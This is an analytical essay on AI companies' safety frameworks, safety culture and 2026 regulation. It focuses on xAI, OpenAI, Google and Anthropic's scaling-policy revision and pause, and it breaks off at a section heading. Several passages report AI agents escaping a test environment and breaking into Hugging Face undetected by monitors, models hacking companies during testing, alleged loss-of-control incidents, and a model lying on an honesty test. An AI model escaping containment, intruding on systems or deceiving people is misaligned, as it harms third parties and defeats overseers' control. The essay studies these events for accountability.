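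The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and any answers companies gave to a questionnaire. The index reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

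| Company | Framework, overall score | Framework, culture score | Tone from the top | Safety index, overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | 50% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 20% | 25% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 3% | 10% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 58% | 50% | F |

The two assessments disagree about xAI mainly on culture. Its overall framework score was below the median, and its 5 per cent for safeguards was the lowest of the twelve. A company has to describe particular measures and how it will test them to score well on safeguards, but it can earn half marks for tone with a few serious sentences. xAI's grades in the index were also low. Its best were two Ds, for its framework and for sharing information, and it failed on governance, current harms and existential safety.

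The index also calls for caution, because xAI did not answer the questionnaire and the experts may have missed a safety team that did exist. They also judged the company about ten months after it published the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, and staff could have left in between. Still, a working safety team usually publishes some of its work, such as research papers or detailed evaluations. Google DeepMind's 10 per cent is even less informative about its staff, because the practices its framework mentions are in other documents, which Stelling and colleagues did not grade.

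Changes to a framework reveal more than its text alone. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may" do so, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but a later version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The later version also dropped the example of a doubled rate of progress from its threshold for automated AI research.

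Neither company clearly justified these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. This looks like the behavior of people who relax a rule as soon as they can, but the companies may have simplified the public description without changing their internal practices. An explanation would have helped outsiders tell which had happened. Anthropic published extensive reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

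### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for danger and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each company had done what it promised.

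The study used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and settled the remaining cases with their co-authors. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

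The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company that scored zero may still have kept it, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. Some high scores are equally unreliable as a guide to conduct. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because several of them had no models that produce either and received full marks by default.

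One question, fairly close to safety culture, asked whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of its products. To score a point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection did so. Inflection scored just 37 per cent overall, while OpenAI came first without this point. Google earned the point although Google DeepMind scored poorly for tone, which suggests that a company's description of its teams' powers can be more informative than its description of its values.

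Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything, since a company that already tested its models before 2023 would receive the same credit as one that began because of the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. The researchers suspected that the early group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, including what they would have done anyway.

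### Disputes over evaluations in 2026

Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence of good conduct, while the Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for broken promises. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's argument that a High rating also called for protection against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the extra protection was necessary only for models that could also work independently over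 long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

OpenAI had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

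Staff who only want to appear compliant would likely favor the reading of a rule that requires the least work, and OpenAI's reading did spare it extra work. But OpenAI rated the model High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold. A company determined to do as little as possible could have used this uncertainty to avoid the rating. The dispute is better evidence of a badly written rule than of what OpenAI's staff believed about the danger.

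Google faced a similar complaint the same month. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account. On 12 February Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

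When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. Its staff may still have tested the model properly, but for a week outsiders had to rely on Google's word for the results.

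The clearest case is xAI's, because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. One result this close to the limit could be chance, but several would suggest that developers were trying to meet the limit rather than to make their models honest.

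These disputes show that a precise promise helps outsiders even when a company doesn't keep it. Outsiders could compare xAI's score with the limit it had set. A company that had promised only to take honesty seriously could have released the same model without breaking its word. But the cases don't show how often companies comply, since watchdogs have little reason to write about releases that went as promised.

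### Models used inside the company

Customers, journalists and rival researchers can test a model once a company releases it. Before then, almost nobody outside the company can see how staff are using it or which safeguards are switched on, so internal use is one of the areas where compliance is hardest for outsiders to check.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards were missing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not say which. Two companies had already acknowledged such gaps. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI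 said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they lacked the monitoring and filters used on public versions.

Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards for a test, because if a model refuses every request to write an attack, they can't find out whether it could write one. The European Union's code for AI developers recommends that evaluators have access to versions with few guardrails. This reason applies to refusals and blocking filters, but not to the barriers that isolate the test environment or to monitoring that only records what the model does, since neither has to interfere with the measurement. OpenAI had some monitoring in place, but its own report showed that the monitoring failed to flag what the agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction)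 were doing.

The missing safeguards could mean that staff take less care where the public can't see. They could also mean that staff believed the test environment was secure, or that they thought of safeguards as protection against customers and had not considered that the model itself could be dangerous. An investigator could narrow this down by finding out whether anyone had asked for more monitoring before July, and what managers answered.

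The attack also led to a dispute about OpenAI's highest danger level, Critical. If a model reaches this level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before continuing to develop it. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project also thought a plain reading of the framework would put the model at that level. Neither had inside access to the model, so they were applying the published definition to what they knew of the incident.

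### What the law requires

A company that breaks a promise in its framework may now also be breaking the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains its main requirements and those of New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and at least one very large model, to publish a framework and follow it. A company that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries give officials some information about work the public can't observe, though the companies make the assessments themselves.

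The RAISE Act is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The EU's code explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agree to have independent outside evaluators assess each new model unless the new model is at least as safe as an existing one. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate its compliance in other ways.

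| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

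Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI as well, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Of the three, only the EU's code addresses culture by name, in a measure on the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". Kodama and Chen summarise the code as requiring companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, give risk managers enough resources and independence, and reward them for estimating risk correctly. The measure also commits companies to "not retaliating in any form" against people who report dangers to the authorities.

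These requirements concern the conditions that let people act on their convictions. An official can check whether a company has a reporting channel, how much money its risk team receives and whether bonuses depend on launch dates, but will find it harder to establish whether engineers feel free to contradict their directors. A company could therefore satisfy much of the measure with policies and budgets while its staff remained silent, as staff did at Snorre Alpha.

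So far, enforcement has relied partly on other laws. In February 2026 the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

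On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under a general law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. Bonta claimed that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He asked the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

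According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court confirms these figures, they will show that the company's public reports were a poor guide to its internal record. They would not by themselves show that OpenAI intended to deceive, because the company and the investigators may have counted different things as a loss of control.

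### Publication under legal compulsion

Before these laws, publishing a framework was voluntary, though governments encouraged it. Six companies that had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul had still not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Observers could therefore learn something about a company if it kept its promise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a law, a company that believed in the danger would publish a framework with probability 0.90, and a company that cared only about appearances would do so with probability 0.50. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would raise her probability that the company believed in the danger from 0.50 to 0.64 when it published a framework. If a law raised the probabilities of publishing to 0.99 and 0.97, an identically worded framework would raise hers only to about 0.51, because almost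 any company would publish one.

Outsiders can learn about a company's safety culture from what it does beyond the legal minimum. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Gallagher criticises the arrangement, arguing that the compliance document describes levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments have no legal force.

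A company that wanted to avoid its obligations could have separated its more detailed policy from its legally enforceable commitments, but so could one with strong convictions and careful lawyers. Ambitious promises become riskier to make once breaking one can lead to a fine, particularly when nobody knows which safeguards will work. The separation may even help outsiders judge Anthropic's motives, since no law requires it to follow the more detailed policy. But the public loses the power to enforce the promises in that policy.

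The same incentive applies to every company the law covers. Stelling and colleagues found that existing frameworks are better suited to helping staff work out how to manage new risks, where flexible language is useful, than to helping outsiders hold the company to account, which requires specific promises. A legal penalty for breaking promises encourages companies to keep them, but it also encourages companies to promise less unless the law sets a demanding minimum.

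### The case for enforceable conformity

One could reply that the public doesn't need AI companies to be sincere. A patient benefits from a nurse's clean hands whether she washed them out of conviction or because an auditor was nearby. On this view, legislators should stop worrying about what engineers believe and make sure someone checks their work.

The strongest evidence for this comes from the chemical industry, where companies that joined a voluntary safety code without inspections or penalties improved more slowly than those outside it. A company's commitment to safety is also fragile, because committed employees leave, new executives arrive, and a sincere company that delays a model may lose customers to a careless one. A rule that binds every company removes some of that disadvantage. The law can't make people worry about safety, but it can require tests, and an inspector can check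 whether they took place.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach of California's SB 53. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and lets the government check their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for better laws and avoids rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. It also says that California needs more people and organisations capable of carrying out the checks.

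The existing rules have three weaknesses as a substitute for a company's own conviction. The first is that their penalties are small. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is like fining someone with $730,000 one dollar. In the experiments with imaginary factories, a weak penalty led people to treat an ethical question as a business decision. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding of guilt could do more damage than the fine, but a company might still reasonably decide that launching early was worth it.

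Companies also write the standards they have to meet. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework required almost nothing. This would be means–ends decoupling with a government's approval. Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, an independent board writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the results they want from AI companies and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argues that AI is changing too quickly for officials to define the best standards, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength.

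Even a large fine and an independent standard would not address dangers that nobody has listed. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for any commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. An inspector can punish a company for skipping a required test for biological danger. But if a model develops a harmful ability that no standard mentions, the first person able to stop the work will probably be an engineer who notices something odd in the results, and no rule will require her to report it.

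## An insider's account of Anthropic's scaling policy

Most of the evidence about AI companies' frameworks comes from people outside the companies, but Holden Karnofsky has worked on Anthropic's from the inside. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, the kind of framework that Anthropic was the first to publish. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. When version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026, he published a long personal account of the good and bad effects that earlier versions had had on the company.

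Karnofsky had strong reasons to defend the new version. He had argued for it for about a year, he works for Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. His account of the harm the old policy did supports his own rewrite. He had also promoted the original idea, so describing the good it did vindicates his earlier work, though it makes the rewrite harder to defend. His most awkward admissions deserve the most trust. He wrote that staff felt pressure to reach convenient conclusions about dangerous abilities, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

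### If-then promises

The first version, in September 2023, consisted largely of promises to go no further with a model that reached a capability threshold until stronger safeguards were ready. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models available then. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and later explained that it had hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models could do (Anthropic, 2026).

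Karnofsky recalls three aims for these policies. The first was to act as a forcing function, a public goal or requirement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. The other two were to try out practices that laws might later require and to build agreement about which dangers were real. He maintains that a long voluntary pause was never a core aim. Many readers of the policy dispute this.

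Anthropic loosened some of the rules well before the rewrite. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the second version, in October 2024, replaced fixed testing requirements, such as a sixfold safety margin between a model and a threshold, with more general ones. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Its reasons were technical both times. It argued in 2024 that testing methods were changing too fast for such specific rules, and in 2025 that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into separate levels, so the promise would add needless complexity.

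### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having shown that its models could help someone make a weapon. By Karnofsky's account, it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The policy limited Anthropic's choices by putting the burden of proof on the company, but a reluctant company could have persuaded itself that a weaker case was good enough.

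The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. They had to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Karnofsky thinks researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to build them into live products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same checks. These people had different managers, other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, some would have made the effort and others wouldn't have, and the models would have remained easy to jailbreak.

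He attributes most of the policy's force to what Chwe calls common knowledge. Everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it, so anyone whose decision endangered the goal could expect objections and perhaps a complaint to someone senior. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in the relevant decisions and met regularly with the departments involved.

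This is largely a description of visible conformity. Karnofsky expects that if staff miss one of the company's newer public goals, "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this". But he also thinks that policies like this depend on some employees taking them seriously. In his view, those employees do good work in the spirit of the policy, and rival companies then feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. If he is right, asking whether a company's staff are convinced or conforming may be too simple, because a few convinced people can set a goal that hundreds of conforming colleagues then carry out.

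The company also wanted a written explanation, for its board and the public, of why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that collecting the information in one place showed staff where their safeguards were weakest. He hadn't planned for the report to influence later decisions, but when someone proposed exempting a customer or changing how a classifier worked, colleagues often remarked that "we'll have to explain why" in the next update. Nobody had forbidden these changes, but expecting to explain them made people think harder first. This effect gives little protection to safeguards that the report never mentioned.

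Only Karnofsky's judgement supports the claim that Anthropic would have done much less without the policy. Some other companies now run similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic regards this as a sign of its influence, but the idea might have spread anyway. Karnofsky isn't sure that the protection was worth the effort it took.

Karnofsky is less positive about security. The ASL-3 standard also covered theft of a model's weights, and staff disagreed about what it required. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic settled the question by amending the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only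 highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That may be correct, but a company that only wanted to appear compliant would also lower a standard in the same month it declared the standard met. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on the weights drew effort away from duller measures that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

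### Thresholds nobody wanted to cross

The next safety level was far more demanding. Staff generally understood that it would require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible".

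Karnofsky found that the urgency of the ASL-3 work had disappeared. Staff could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could do enormous damage to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

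In one public judgement from this period, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing this threshold would have obliged the company to write a detailed safety case rather than to pause, so the pressure was probably weaker than at the next threshold. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which partly made up for the doubtful judgement. But like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, Anthropic had an ambiguous test result and a strong reason to prefer one interpretation, and outsiders still can't tell whether its experts would have reached the same conclusion if nothing had depended on it.

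Karnofsky also warned that people who implement a rule they think unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter and neglect its spirit. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic could relieve pressure on the people who make such judgements by removing the serious consequence or by having somebody else make the judgements. Karnofsky wanted more outside review but saw obstacles. A reviewer would read highly sensitive information, and the company would have little recourse if the verdict were unfair. Many Anthropic employees also have friends at the nonprofits best qualified to review it, and could become major donors to them. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but they don't show that Anthropic had to drop the consequence. Karnofsky's case for dropping it rests mainly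 on his belief that pausing unilaterally would be a mistake.

### What version 3.0 changed

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0, mainly because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

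The company still promised to delay in two situations. In one, it is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In February, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

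The table compares the old policy with version 3.0 and with the text in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards fall short, with an escape clause | Promised only in the two situations that depend on competitors | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
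| ASL-3 weapons safeguards | Required | Kept | Kept |
| Security against state-backed hackers | Expected at ASL-4 | A recommendation to the whole industry | The same |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models | The same, with a stated cut-off date |
| Staff who see the unredacted report | No Risk Reports yet | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
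| Outside review of Risk Reports | No Risk Reports yet | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Also at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic also kept its channels for reporting breaches of the policy and its ban on contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns. It added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals that the company grades itself on. The roadmap was meant to preserve the forcing function that Karnofsky valued, with targets hard enough to require effort but realistic enough that staff would try to meet them. He compared this to a runner who goes faster when attempting a personal record than a world record.

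The later versions strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. The Trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers, but fewer employees were guaranteed access to the full report. By July, a model also counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. The other test was still a doubling in the rate of progress. In the policy's example, the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms grows ninefold a year, and would have to grow 81-fold a year to meet that test. A company could get very close to either condition before any promise to delay applied.

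### A commitment or a living document

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest case against the revision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He reproduces an old online exchange in which somebody complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were very clear, and suggested that the critic hadn't read them. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to a mast, as Odysseus had himself tied to resist the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company against state-backed hackers.

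Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose replies Mowshowitz quotes, conceded much of this. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many colleagues had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he had been among those at fault. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who worried about safety. But he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example, and Hubinger defended it by saying he had described where the lines were without promising that they would never move. Karnofsky was surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of who had promised what. His own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses that would let a careful company continue if careless ones were about to overtake it.

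The dates support the critics. According to Thomas, many staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 with the public commitment still in its first sentence. So for about a year, outsiders were reading a firmer promise than Karnofsky, who was rewriting it, wanted to keep. The company could have warned readers that it was reconsidering the promise, even though drafting a new policy takes time and the board approved the final text only shortly before its release.

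Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. He now advises it to describe what it is "intending" to do and to stop using the word "committed".

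In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund reach a mixed verdict and explain that the old promise was always conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed this if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Anthropic dropped the promise without ever invoking this clause. Karnofsky feared that invoking it would alarm nobody and would teach other companies to discard commitments once they became inconvenient.

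Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They regretted the loss of the pause commitment, which had made it more embarrassing to release a poorly protected model, and they expected some companies to loosen their own policies without adopting the new reports. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses most of the redactions, and they would have liked firm commitments on matters such as minimum staffing for the roadmap. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

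### Two readings of the revision

Karnofsky argues that the rule no longer reduced the danger, because pausing alone would encourage less careful rivals and, in the political climate of early 2026, make Anthropic look alarmist. He doesn't claim that the danger itself had lessened, though people who care about danger should ask whether it has when a rule can be relaxed. He says the rule was also making the cautious people who abandoned it worse at judging risk.

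A less flattering reading is that Anthropic followed the policy while it was easy to follow and changed it when compliance was about to become much harder. The company kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which by its own account it had implemented at reasonable cost, and gave up the promise that could have halted its business. At the time, its leaders thought the more demanding thresholds might be less than two years away.

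The revision alone is not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Karnofsky predicted that a company that had made the promise only to look good would abandon it once it clearly began to constrain the company. He also argued that a sincere company should abandon it because it distorted people's judgement. Both kinds of company would therefore end up with something like version 3.0. Anthropic acted before a threshold forced it to and explained its reasons at length, which is more than xAI or Google DeepMind did when they weakened their frameworks. But a company protecting its reputation would also want to revise early, since a change just before a profitable release would look much worse.

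Later conduct should differ more between the two cases. If staff were cautious people freed from a bad rule, they would be more willing to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would no longer oblige them to stop. They would publish conclusions that hurt the company, keep the weapons classifiers strict when customers complained, and sometimes accept an expensive delay that the policy didn't demand. If staff had only been conforming, the company would grant more and more exemptions to the classifiers, replace missed goals with easier ones, and conclude each time that its competitors made a delay pointless.

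### Conduct since the rewrite

Anthropic has met several of its roadmap goals. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the outsiders' findings between April and September. It had initially been only moderately confident of success. These results suggest that non-binding goals can get work done, as Karnofsky hoped. They are weaker evidence of conviction, because the company chose goals it expected to reach and judged the outcome itself.

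The weapons safeguards also seem to still be in place. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company announced in September that it had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. But blocking a few suspicious customers costs the company little and brings good publicity, so a count of exemptions granted and refused would be better evidence.

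Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a better test of candour. It lists as a limitation the possibility that the models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, which is uncomfortable for a developer to publish. However, METR found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, though it agreed that the risk was probably low. In November, Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Techkoll's AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If this meant declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, the company delivered unwelcome news at an awkward time, which Karnofsky said the rewrite would make easier.

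The most important evidence came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also disclosed a delay in training. In September, Amodei had called for developers to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

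Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect any leading company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period and this seriously hurt the company. A long pause would therefore be strong evidence for the more generous reading, and it would come from a company that nine months earlier had removed its general promise to pause.

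The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether Anthropic had a choice. If it had a highly capable model and a clear lead, its own policy already required it to delay, and the pause would show that it kept a commitment rather than that it made a voluntary sacrifice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the pause, also proposed new legislation, so the company could gain influence as well as lose sales. Amodei still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether. A model withheld from the public can also continue to speed up research inside the company.

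Outsiders will learn more from the pause if a competitor releases a stronger model while it lasts. A company that was pausing for show would then have a good excuse to resume releases. If Anthropic continued the pause, or ended it only after explaining which safeguards had improved, there would be much stronger evidence that it was acting out of conviction.

In October Anthropic added to its roadmap a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Readers of the framework can check whether it lists any circumstances in which Anthropic would slow down even if its competitors did not.

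## OpenAI's costly decisions in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several months before Anthropic announced its pause. In August it disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. In September it paused training again and called off the release of a new model. As with Anthropic, how much these decisions show about the company's safety culture depends partly on whether it had a choice. OpenAI had promised some of these precautions in its framework, and a public embarrassment gave it other reasons to take all of them.

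### From the July incident to GPT-6.2

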